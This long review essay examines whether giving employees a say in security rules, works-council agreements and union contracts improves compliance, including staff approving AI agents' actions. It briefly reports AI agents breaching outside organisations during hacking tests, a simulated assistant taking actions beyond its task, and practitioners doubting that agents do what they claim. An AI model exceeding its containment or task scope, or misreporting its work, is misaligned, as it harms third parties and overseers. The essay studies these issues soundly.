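Chen, Sacré and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training*, drew on the earlier workshops but measured what people did. They studied phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving away information or installing harmful software. The 105 participants worked at a European university and formed three groups of 35:

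- One group analysed real phishing emails and discussed their experiences, how vulnerable they felt and how to respond.
- Another group took the role of attackers and tried to deceive colleagues in the same session.
- The comparison group got no training.

The university's IT team sent everyone three harmless test emails between 20 and 50 days after the first questionnaire. Employees could click on the link, ignore the email or report it. Each group had 35 people, so it received 105 emails in total.

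| Group | Reports | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 47 | 3 |
| Role-playing | 47 | 4 |
| No training | 18 | 3 |

Reporting matters because the security team can warn everyone else after the first report. In one test, five people reported the email within a minute. The training did not reduce clicking, but so few people clicked that the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement. The researchers had told everyone to expect test emails, which probably made all three groups more careful than usual.

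The researchers put people in the comparison group if too few others had chosen the same time slot to hold a training session, so the group was not strictly random. Before training, 6 of these 35 people mentioned blocking or reporting when asked how they dealt with suspicious emails, compared with 13 in the discussion group and 11 in the role-playing group. That difference could be due to chance, but some of the later gap in reporting may have existed from the start.

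Still, the gap in reporting is large, and it is a difference in behaviour. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust questionnaires in this field, because neither people's confidence in dealing with phishing nor their stated willingness to seek help predicted how many test emails they reported.

Both trained groups also had a 20-minute lesson on phishing, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of talking and the lesson. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Zheng and Becker that comes closer to separating them, because its comparison group also got training. Employees who learned to think like an attacker became almost three times less susceptible to phishing than those who watched a video. A large Swiss study in 2022 found that showing people a lesson when they clicked on a test email did not make them more resilient.

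These results suggest that active training can change what people do about phishing. But reporting an email takes a moment and participants didn't have to give anything up, whereas an access limit can delay someone's work every day. Participants also learned to apply the university's existing reporting procedure and had no say in it.

More recent work has mostly returned to measuring intentions. Adomako, Mumuni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 688 temporary and part-time staff at Ghanaian universities for *Exploring the Drivers of Information Security Policy Compliance Among Contingent Employees*. Staff who reported sharing more security knowledge tended to view security policy more favourably (a correlation of 0.62), and those who viewed it more favourably were more likely to say they would comply (0.60). All the answers came from the same questionnaire, and sharing knowledge with colleagues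 differs from helping to write the policy.

The researchers also conclude that knowledge sharing affects attitudes more than punishment or colleagues' expectations do. This ranking is unreliable as published because the estimates behind it do not fit the paper's own correlations. Three of the estimates alone imply a correlation of at least 0.55 between colleagues' expectations and attitude, and the other two should raise it further, but the reported figure is 0.51.

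### How common is unapproved AI use?

AI tools give employees a new reason to break security rules. Pasting a document into a public chatbot can save an hour, but it can also send confidential data outside the firm. Estimates of how many people do this vary widely, partly because surveys measure different things.

The largest independent source is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), although KPMG also sells advice on AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. About half of the employees who used AI said they had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into public tools. Almost half admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules.

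Such behaviour was more common where the employer had banned generative AI (67 per cent) or had a policy to guide its use (56 per cent) than where there was no policy (33 per cent). But it is easier to break a rule where one exists, and firms with the most sensitive data have the most reason to impose a ban, so the report's suggestion that bans may be ineffective does not follow from these figures.

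The percentages also cover only employees who use AI. Suppose a ban leads 80 out of 100 employees to stop using AI, and two-thirds of the other 20 admit to breaking the rules. A survey of users would give a rate of 67 per cent, although only about 13 of the 100 employees had admitted to breaking the rules. The figure for bans is the least certain because bans were rare, affecting about 6 per cent of employees.

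Many employees do not know what the rules are. In the same survey, 19 per cent could not say whether their employer had a policy on generative AI. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of teams in a software organisation, reports that 41 of the 65 people asked knew of no AI policy there, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and only 6 said they knew it and followed it. The study does not establish what policy, if any, the organisation had. Staff who had helped to write one would at least have known that it existed.

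### Do the people who set AI policy follow it?

None of these surveys compares employees who helped to write an AI policy with employees who did not, so it is unclear whether helping makes them more likely to follow it. The nearest evidence is a March 2026 survey of 2,001 British and American employees, commissioned by the IT company TrustedTech. *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31 per cent of employees below them.

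If influence over the rules were enough to secure compliance, senior staff should have complied more than they did. But the survey included no question about whether each decision-maker had worked on the AI policy. Senior staff may also have more tasks that AI can speed up and less reason to fear punishment. The result is a reason not to assume that having authority over a rule makes people follow it, but it is little evidence of what would happen if junior staff were involved.

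TrustedTech's commercial survey, *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*, gives 48 per cent as the overall share using unapproved tools. That is the average of 65 per cent for decision-makers and 31 per cent for other staff, so decision-makers seem to have made up about half of the sample. The same rates would give an overall share of 34 per cent in a firm where decision-makers were a tenth of the staff.

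PagerDuty (2026), another technology company, found that 66 per cent of office professionals at large companies had used AI at work although they believed it was against the rules. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes a survey of 6,000 employees by the computer maker Lenovo, in which between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and having ever broken a rule is a much broader category than working outside IT control.

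*Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a survey in which 52 per cent of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33 per cent said these fully met their needs. Among those who used unapproved tools, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew about this and supported it.

When a manager approves of a breach, the employee has two conflicting rules and will probably follow the one her manager enforces. Rewriting the official policy with staff may not help unless line managers also accept it. Asking staff which tools they need could help more, since they have much less reason to use an unapproved tool if an approved one does the job. Firms could learn which tools staff need from a good survey, without giving employees any share in the decision.

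### When staff supervise an AI agent

A chatbot policy limits what an employee may type. With an AI agent, which carries out a series of actions by itself, containment limits what the software can reach, and the employee's job is often to approve its next action.

Suppose a supervisor has to approve 200 actions a day by the call centre's agent software, and all but one are harmless. She may soon approve them without reading them, and the log will still record that a person checked every action. The surgical teams' checklists were misleading in the same way, because the teams ticked every box but skipped most of the checks.

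Supervisors could help by identifying routine requests, so that the software sends them fewer actions to review and they can check each one properly. This is an inference from research on checklists and security workload, and a company would need to test it with planted errors. Supervisors' experience is less useful for judging rare dangers, especially where a single lapse can defeat the control.

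### Staff and controls at AI developers

Companies that develop AI have to contain their own systems as well as restrict their staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies paused some work and tightened internal controls.

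No public account seems to describe whether the employees who work under the new limits helped to choose them, or how closely they have followed them. Security and safety specialists, who are employees too, presumably designed many of the controls. It is unclear whether other staff had a say, such as a researcher whose experiment now has to wait for a security review.

The incorrect set-up at Anthropic suggests one way that involving researchers could matter. Containment can fail because someone misunderstood how a test environment was connected, even if nobody resented the rules or tried to get round them. Researchers who use the environment every day might notice such a mistake, which is a reason to consult them even if doing so doesn't improve their attitude.

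In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter seeking tools to pace AI development. Employees may therefore ask for controls as well as resist them, and a company that expects only resistance may overlook people who would help.

The letter is evidence only that employees accept a particular kind of control. An employee may support a tool for pacing development, which restrains companies, but find an access limit a nuisance because it restrains her.

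## What happens when works councils and unions negotiate over AI?

The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter could ask for controls, but the letter gave them no power over their employers. Works councils and unions sometimes have such power. In Germany, an employer may need the works council's agreement before it switches on an AI system, and Hollywood writers won limits on AI with a strike of almost five months.

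Negotiators have won real restrictions on what employers may do with AI, mainly where they had strong legal rights or could stop production. There is much less evidence about how employees behave afterwards. German researchers who asked managers and council members, but not employees, report that employees accept AI more where the works council is involved. Studies of individual agreements describe the terms but include little about grievances or compliance.

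### When a German employer needs the council's agreement

Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "intended" very broadly and applies the right to any equipment objectively suitable for monitoring, whether or not the employer plans to look at the data, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked #17* (2024).

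The call centre's scoring software would need the works council's agreement. The software that asks a supervisor to approve an AI agent's refunds probably would too, if it logs who approved each refund and how long they took. The firm might keep the log only to investigate mistakes, but a manager could also use it to find slow supervisors. A control meant to restrict an AI agent can therefore need the council's agreement because of the records it creates about staff.

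Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), another law firm's overview, lists more than a dozen rights that an AI project can trigger. The employer needs the council's agreement on rules for how staff use AI, AI-based principles for assessing staff, and guidelines for selecting them, such as for redundancy. On other matters, such as how a planned system will affect the work, the employer only has to inform and consult the council. If the council needs an expert to assess the system, the employer pays.

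### How the two sides settle a deadlock

If the employer and the council cannot agree on a matter that requires co-determination, either can take it to a conciliation committee, whose decision replaces the missing agreement. Under section 76 of the Act, the committee has equal numbers from each side and an impartial chair, who votes only if the other members fail to reach a majority.

A works council therefore does not have a permanent veto. The committee could allow the call centre to score calls on condition that no score leads to discipline, even if the council wanted no scoring at all. According to Covington, the council can still ask a labour court to stop a launch or suspend a system already in use until the two sides have completed the process.

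A court may also find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on a system the employer introduced without the required consent. An agent who ignored her scores under such a system would look non-compliant in the firm's records, although the employer had broken the rules.

Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting co-determination, and expects employers' associations and unions to propose changes. Much of a works council's bargaining power comes from the delay it can cause, so a faster procedure could weaken the council even if its formal rights stay the same.

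### ChatGPT in a private account

In 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court decided a case in which an employer wanted its staff to use ChatGPT for work. The employer had not installed the program, and staff opened it in a web browser using private accounts. The works council asked the court to make the employer prohibit this use because the employer had not obtained the council's agreement.

The works council lost. According to Freshfields' description of the ruling, the employer could not use ChatGPT to monitor employees because it received no data on who used it, when or for what. OpenAI might record such data, but any resulting pressure on employees did not come from their employer.

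The ruling is narrow. If the employer could see the usage data, or could get it from the provider by agreement, the council would probably have a right to co-determination. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it came from a labour court of first instance. Covington still advises employers to expect co-determination over clear rules on how staff use AI tools.

An employer that relies on the ruling cannot see what staff type into the chatbot. Company accounts would let a security team check whether customer data was leaving the firm, but keeping those records would require the works council's involvement. The law therefore makes the less secure arrangement easier to introduce. A firm that wants both speed and security would do better to agree with its council on who may read the logs and for what purpose.

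### How often employers involve their councils

German employers often leave works councils out despite these rights. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) presents two telephone surveys by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. The surveys covered 385 German firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with a works council and at least 50 employees. The researchers interviewed a manager at each firm, and a council member at 224 firms in the first survey and 233 in the second.

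In 2025, 35 per cent of the councils reported taking part in planning new technology, 53 per cent in introducing it and 44 per cent in overseeing its use. The questions covered new technology in general, so the figures for AI could differ. Employers usually decide during planning whether to adopt a system, so about two-thirds of the councils seem to have been absent when they could most easily have argued against one.

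Krzywdzinski and Wotschack describe two kinds of co-determination. In the cooperative kind, managers regularly involve the works council. In the kind they call conflict-ridden, the council has to fight for rights it already has by law. The two sides also argue about how long pilot projects may last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how to handle performance monitoring and data.

The number of firms with an agreement specifically on AI rose from 4 to 31, still only about 13 per cent of the 233 firms where a council member gave an interview in 2025. Among the 160 firms that took part both times, the number rose from 2 to 12, so the increase does not come from surveying different firms. A count of agreements does not show their terms, just as the count of monitoring techniques in the survey of 29 German organisations could not show how employers used them.

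Many councils were also poorly equipped to negotiate. In 2025, 37 per cent of council members at firms using AI said management had given them enough information to understand it, up from 25 per cent. About half of the councils had done nothing to build expertise in AI. In 28 per cent of cases, council members said the two sides disagreed about what counts as AI. This disagreement matters because the council's right to a paid expert is strongest when the technology is AI.

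### Does involvement make employees accept AI?

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report that the 2024 survey showed a connection between involvement and employees' acceptance of AI, but they don't give its size. In their conclusion, they go further and list greater acceptance as one of the benefits of cooperative co-determination.

The surveys can't support a causal claim, partly because no employee took part. Managers and council members estimated how well employees accepted AI, but neither group necessarily knows what employees think. In 2025, 40 per cent of council members thought acceptance was high or very high, compared with 25 per cent of managers.

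Council members who helped introduce a system may be inclined to believe that their colleagues like it, so here too, asking the same people about both involvement and acceptance could inflate the link between the two. Comparing councils' reports of involvement with managers' ratings of acceptance would avoid this problem.

Changes over time are another test of the claim. Between the two surveys, the share of council members who reported high acceptance rose from 28 to 40 per cent, and the managers' figure rose from 15 to 25 per cent, but involvement did not change significantly.

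Greater council involvement could hardly have produced the rise from 28 to 40 per cent in the share of firms with high acceptance. The assumption most favourable to that explanation is that acceptance was high only in firms that involved their councils. If half of the firms did so in 2024, acceptance must have been high in 56 per cent of those firms to give the overall figure of 28 per cent. At the same rate, 71 per cent of firms would have had to involve their councils in 2025 to reach 40 per cent, but only 53 per cent did.

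The rise must therefore have had another main cause. The researchers suggest that employees had become used to chatbots in their private lives. This explanation is plausible and would apply to firms with and without active councils.

This is consistent with the connection that the researchers found within a single year, since acceptance could rise everywhere and still be higher in firms that involve their councils. But such firms also differ in other ways. Cooperative relations were somewhat more common in larger companies, and acceptance was higher in information technology and finance and where more employees had degrees. Managers may also find it easier to involve the council in a system that staff already like. The researchers could test the connection better by taking the firms that were in both surveys and comparing changes in acceptance between those where involvement had grown and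 those where it had not.

Press coverage has overstated the evidence. *AI Turbo in Operation*, a heise online article about the 2025 survey, states that employees report stressful increases in work less often where management involves the council from the start. The survey did not collect reports from employees, so at best the claim describes what managers and council members thought.

### What Deutsche Telekom agreed

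Case studies show more clearly how councils use their rights. The best documented case is Deutsche Telekom, a former state monopoly with more than 90,000 employees in Germany. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) examines the company's agreements and draws on interviews with members of its group works council, which negotiates for the whole corporation.

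In October 2022, Telekom's management and works council signed a company agreement called the "AI Manifesto". It requires Telekom to tell employees when they are dealing with a learning machine. Only people may draw conclusions that could affect someone's employment, and employees affected by a system's decision can ask for a review. The company may not use AI to analyse or influence employees' emotions, which would rule out some functions of call-scoring software.

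The council then drew up a scale for judging how much harm each system could do to employees. The response depends on the level.

| Level | Potential for harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | No separate rules |
| 2 | Some, for example less freedom to make decisions | Management explains the system and assesses its risks |
| 3 and 4 | Regular or significant, for example from sensors that detect behaviour | Approval before use, or a ban |
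| 5 | Monitoring of behaviour or performance that could affect pay | No introduction without the council's consent |

Management tells the council about a new system as early as possible, and the two sides prepare a profile of what it does. If the profile raises no concerns, the system comes under a general agreement that covers all of the company's IT, and the council ends its review. If it does raise concerns, the two sides negotiate only the points on which the system departs from the general agreement.

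This saves both sides from bargaining over every update. Telekom's management gets its software sooner, and the council can spend its time on the systems that matter instead of arguing each time about whether it has a right to be involved. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), the CHRO Association's guide for personnel directors, similarly recommends writing agreements around categories of use, such as decision support or profiling, because specific tools will be replaced within 18 months.

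This kind of framework depends on someone classifying each system at the right level. If a profile describes call-scoring software as a training aid, the software might be classified as level 2 and only later be used to help determine bonuses. The Manifesto addresses this risk by letting the council demand an unscheduled check when it has signs that a system is being used in breach of the agreement.

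### What gave the council leverage

Co-determination law applies to every German works council, so it cannot by itself explain why Telekom's council got so much. Haipeter and colleagues point to the resources behind the council. Almost 80 per cent of the workforce belongs to a union. The group works council has 27 members and a specialist IT committee, the employer pays for their training, and the company has a long tradition of cooperation with its unions. Telekom also develops AI itself, so the council can influence a system more easily than if the company bought a finished product.

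IBM's German operation signed an AI agreement in 2020. Before settling the terms, managers, works council members, IT specialists and representatives of severely disabled employees attended joint workshops on how the technology worked. An earlier framework had already excluded the use of IT systems to control performance or behaviour. At Siemens, the works council had obtained data protection guidelines and "AI cards" that describe what each application does and how it might affect jobs. But by 2023 the council had no general agreement on AI and was still reacting to systems after they were introduced.

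Negotiating over technology is harder in smaller firms. The metalworkers' union IG Metall sent consultants and union officials to nearly 100 companies, where they held up to ten workshops per company to help works councils bargain over digital technology. Haipeter and colleagues report that about 20 agreements resulted, most of them on procedure. Even with outside help, a right to co-determination evidently does little for a council that lacks the time or knowledge to use it.

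Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, concluded from cases on several continents that workers' representatives achieved more where employers could not easily avoid them (for example, by outsourcing the work), where institutions supported a collective voice for workers, and where unions also defended people outside their core membership. Telekom is a favourable case by these standards, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in an average firm.

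### Did the agreements change behaviour at work?

Members of Telekom's council told the researchers that they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. The agreement may work so well that managers no longer propose systems they know the council would reject, or the council may be approving systems it ought to question. The low number of vetoes is consistent with both explanations, and the council members who described the veto had also negotiated it.

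Haipeter and colleagues do not report whether grievances fell or whether employees used the approved systems as intended. A year after the Manifesto, its rules were still in what they call a learning phase, and they ask for more research on how such agreements work in practice. Telekom could help answer these questions by comparing complaints, requests for review and use of unapproved tools before and after particular systems went through the new procedure.

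The effect on ordinary employees may also be weak because they are far from the negotiations. The group council has to explain its compromises to nearly a thousand local council members before employees hear of them.

More recent work also focuses on how workers gain influence. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils' attempts to shape AI tools at three German information and communications companies, in order to identify the conditions workers need to have influence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project on German works councils, describes the role of worker voice in firms' use of AI as largely unstudied.

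Agreements that restrict surveillance may also miss other ways in which AI shifts power. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2025) examines a case in which managers did not set out to spy on anyone, but their algorithmic management system still centralised knowledge of the work and left workers with less power. A ban on monitoring would not have prevented that. Workers would have needed a say over what the system learned from them and who could use that knowledge, much as the repair workers at Örebro did.

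### Call centres in Germany and Norway

*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compares call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. In both, workers' representatives protected some privacy and discretion from remote monitoring and software that organises staff's work, but the two groups relied on different kinds of legal power.

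At the German company, the works council used co-determination to get a framework agreement. Gaskell's blog post about the study, *Collective Voice Helps Ensure That AI Is Deployed Properly At Work*, reports that managers had to consult the council before acquiring new technology and disclose what they planned to buy over the next few years. They could use AI only in ways that improved the working environment and kept employees' data private.

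The Norwegian union had no equivalent right to withhold its agreement. When the company introduced software that recorded what agents did on their screens, the union objected and took the matter to the country's Data Protection Authority, which ruled the system illegal. The ruling gave the union enough leverage to bring managers back into negotiations.

In Germany, a works council can settle problems before agents start working under a system. The Norwegian route takes effect later and requires an outside authority to intervene, but data protection law covers every worker, including those at firms with no union or works council. An agent at a small German firm without a council may therefore have less protection in practice than the strong rights in the Works Constitution Act suggest.

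The study also found that the employer in Norway did not comply with the rules at first. Such evidence is rare, as studies of workplace controls usually measure whether workers comply. An agreement over AI mostly restricts the employer, so a complete test of its effects would have to cover both sides. Workers may have good reason to break the terms if managers quietly do so.

### Hollywood writers win limits on AI

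Unlike German works councils, American unions may call strikes. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. Fortune (2023) reported that no issue resonated more during the strike than the use of AI in script writing, although it had at first seemed to be one of the union's lesser demands.

WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the union's guide for members, sets out the terms it won:

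- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as literary material. A studio cannot hand a writer an AI-generated script and pay her the lower fee for a rewrite.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it gives her contains AI-generated text.
- A writer may use AI if the studio consents and she follows its policies, but the studio cannot require her to use it.
- The studios must meet the union to discuss how they use AI and how they intend to.

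These terms protect writers' pay more than they limit AI. A studio may still generate a script with AI, but doing so no longer saves it the cost of a first draft. If writers become more willing to accept AI, it will be because they got a better deal.

LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* explains that the WGA contract did not explicitly forbid studios to train AI on writers' scripts. The union only reserved the right to argue that existing contracts or the law prohibit this training, which left a major dispute open.

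Negotiations for the next contract went much more smoothly. Fortune (2026) reported a tentative deal in early April, about four weeks before the old contract expired. According to the WGA (2026), 90 per cent of voting members approved it, by 4,282 votes to 456. The new contract runs until May 2030.

The newer WGA contract keeps the 2023 terms and adds that a studio must notify the union in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers. The WGA's summary of the contract mentions no right to refuse, even though the union had stopped work for months over AI.

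The evidence doesn't justify crediting the 2023 AI terms with the peaceful settlement of 2026. The union's main concern that year was its health fund, which was running short of money, and its president referred to a shrinking industry. Writers who had recently gone almost five months without pay may also have been reluctant to strike again. The vote covered the whole contract, so it shows only that most voters preferred the package to another fight.

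Actors also reached an agreement in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one. Union leaders expect this and other terms to keep such performers rare. Mondaq's *AI Stays At Center Stage At Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* adds that producers must go through a bargaining process to use one in a role that a person would otherwise play. How much the value requirement protects actors will depend on how the two sides interpret "significant" when a producer first tests it.

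### Have studios and writers kept to the contract?

The main evidence on compliance comes from the writers' union. While the 2023 contract was in force, the union's magazine, Written By, reported that the union had met separately with every major studio about AI, as the contract required. The union said it had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on AI-generated material.

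The meetings are modest evidence of compliance, because the union would have known if a studio had refused to attend. The second finding is much weaker evidence. The union depends on studios to disclose AI-generated text and on writers to report it, but a studio that wanted to break the rule would not disclose it. A writer may be unable to tell that an executive's notes came from a chatbot, or may keep quiet for fear of losing the next job.

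Studios may also have had little reason to use AI for scripts in those years, even without a contract. Comparing productions covered by the contract with similar ones outside it would help show whether its terms affected studios' use of AI.

The article does not address whether writers comply with the rules on their own use of AI. A writer needs the studio's consent to use AI, but she usually works out of its sight and could save hours by using it without asking. Many employees in other jobs admit to using AI against their employer's rules. Writers had more reason than most to take their rules seriously because they had gone on strike for them, but their compliance still needs to be measured.

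The contract settled one kind of conflict by giving writers the right to refuse to use ChatGPT. Before it, a studio could have treated a writer's refusal as a refusal to do her job. Such disputes should become less common even if attitudes to AI don't improve.

### What the EU will require employers to tell workers

Most workers have neither a German works council nor a union that could stop production. In the European Union, Article 26(7) of the AI Act will require employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before putting a high-risk AI system into use at work.

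High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, assign tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The call-scoring software would be high-risk. An employer could introduce a chatbot that drafts emails without notice under this article, because such a chatbot normally would not be high-risk.

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments which took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including those in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Call centres in the EU therefore need not notify staff under the Act until December 2027, though national law may already require more.

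A right to be informed is much weaker than a right to consent. Under Article 26(7) alone, a firm could announce the software one day and start scoring calls the next, even if its agents objected. The Act leaves existing national rights in place, so a German works council could still insist on an agreement first. But Haipeter and colleagues point out that most European countries with statutory participation rights limit them to information and consultation. The Norwegian data agreements of the 1970s already gave shop stewards documentation and time to comment, not just notice.

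A notice can still help workers use their other rights, since a union can hardly complain to a data protection authority about recording software it doesn't know about. There is less reason to expect a notice to make workers accept the technology. An employer can tell agents that software will score their calls but not give the thorough reasons, or show the concern, that made smokers more accepting of a smoking ban.

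## Which findings carry over from factories to AI deployments?

A smoking ban and a call-scoring system differ enough that a result from one may not hold for the other. Governments face the same problem when they consider copying a programme from another country. *The Generalizability Puzzle*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a lesson that taught Kenyan schoolchildren how much more common HIV was among older men. Over the next year, the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 per cent. Rwanda's government wanted to know whether the lesson would work there. Researchers spent two weeks asking Rwandan teenagers what they knew, found that most girls already knew older men were riskier, and advised against using the lesson there.

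A finding carries over if the mechanism behind it operates in the new setting. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) adds that the mechanism's "support factors", the other conditions it needs to work, must be present too. Having a say can lead to compliance through four routes: respect, knowledge, a better deal and good reasons. Respect should carry over most easily because it depends on how managers behave. The other three need conditions that many factories had and many AI deployments lack.

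### An experiment in which people wrote the rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated AI assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. In the second, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

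People who wrote rules blocked 40 per cent of the actions outside the task, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided on every action and 54 per cent for those who had the model's help. The difference between the rule writers and those who decided on every action is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the rule writers and the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups felt about equally in control.

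The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the assistant later asked, the rule-writers approved two-thirds of the actions outside the task, whereas people who decided on everything approved 40 per cent. Part of that difference may arise because the strictest rule-writers had written "never" and so received no requests. This cannot explain the overall result, though, because that result counts all seven actions for everyone.

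The experiment is only a partial guide to workplaces. Nobody's money or data was at risk, participants wrote rules for themselves instead of negotiating with an employer, and Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Still, it gives reason not to assume that people will enforce a limit because they wrote it.

### Do workers understand the hazard?

Harwood's pressers knew their job and could work out how a new piece rate would affect their wages. Crews on Norwegian supply ships knew which steps of a procedure did not fit the work.

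People who supervise AI agents are less sure of what they are supervising. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet 63 per cent had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. Requests for approval can also mislead experts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of file problems, gives the example of a command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

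Knowing that AI agents can cause harm does not seem to make people careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Explaining the danger well may therefore help employers less than Greenberg's study of the smoking ban suggests.

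### Do they bear the risk themselves?

Many safety rules protect the people who follow them. But if an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the loss falls mainly on the customer and the firm, and the developer who approved the action may lose nothing.

About a third of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they reported approving them without close review more often than other developers did. Their tools or workload may explain the difference, so the result does not show that people are careless with other people's safety. But an employer can't assume that high stakes will make staff more careful. A study could better test whether people take less care when others bear the risk by having the same people supervise one agent that can reach their own files and another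 that can reach only a customer's.

### Does the control stay as agreed?

When a piece rate changes, workers see it in their pay, but they may not notice a change to AI software because its name can stay the same.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had four AI models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The models favoured founders from elite universities. A year later, only one of the four was still available under its old name. It still favoured those founders, but only about four-fifths as strongly, so the original audit overstated its current bias.

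Call-centre agents could have the same experience if they test scoring software on old calls and agree to it, and an update that no manager requested then changes it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that firms test every update and block any that does not meet set standards. Staff could help choose the standards and test cases, which would extend their say beyond the first agreement.

### Can the employer change it?

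Harwood's managers set the piece rates, so they could change one in a meeting with workers. An employer who rents an AI model can offer workers less, because the provider decides how long the model stays available. Within a year of Facchini's first audit, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn another from the service Facchini had used to access it. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months, and they gave less than they had promised in both cases that Facchini could check.

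Customers may also be unable to tell which model they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one described in its safety documents. The study looked only at public information, so it would miss any private assurances a large customer might get. A small firm probably could not get them.

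An employer with the skill to run a model on its own computers can avoid much of this problem by doing so. Employers also keep control over how people use the results, so they can keep a promise that scores will not affect pay, even after an update. They may not be able to keep a promise about how the software will judge sympathy, because an update could change that.

### Can anyone see who complies?

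Managers at Harwood could measure workers' output by counting garments, but an AI agent's log doesn't show whether the person who approved a request read it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of requests, according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues. That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most requests may be harmless.

The developers' own accounts are more worrying. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, and only 20 per cent said they logged or audited what their agents did. Even among developers who carefully reviewed the code itself, 61 per cent often approved actions this way. A manager who checked only the finished code would think these developers were diligent. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites similar behaviour in warehouses, where workers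 appear to comply while playing "work games" that undermine the metrics.

Yan could measure how well people supervised the assistant because the experiment included actions they should have refused. Employers could do the same with harmless test requests, much as a university's IT team did with phishing emails.

### Are jobs at stake?

Harwood still needed pressers after it changed how they worked. But a developer who lists every step an AI agent could safely take alone is also helping to identify work her employer may no longer need people to do. This gives her a reason to leave some steps out, which would weaken the main benefit of asking her.

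*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) examines this choice by showing knowledge workers material derived from their own work and asking what they would let an AI system reuse, and under what safeguards. This is a better method than asking whether they support AI in general, but it measures what people agree to share, not whether they later follow a control. It is also unknown whether Hollywood's writers, whose AI terms protect their pay, follow controls afterwards. An employer could learn more by giving some teams a job guarantee before asking for their help, then comparing their contributions and later work with those of teams that got no guarantee.

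### Can the employer disclose the details?

Harwood's managers could show workers two garments, even if what they said about the prices was doubtful. Employers deploying AI may not be able to show workers as much, because the vendor may keep its methods secret, the security team may have to withhold details of attacks, and a firm may not want call-centre agents to know which phrases earn points.

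Independent testing can replace some of this disclosure, but contracts may hinder such testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive use in ways that might discourage outside evaluation. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) advises employers to prepare a technical briefing before negotiations, so that the works council does not have to argue about a vendor's "black box".

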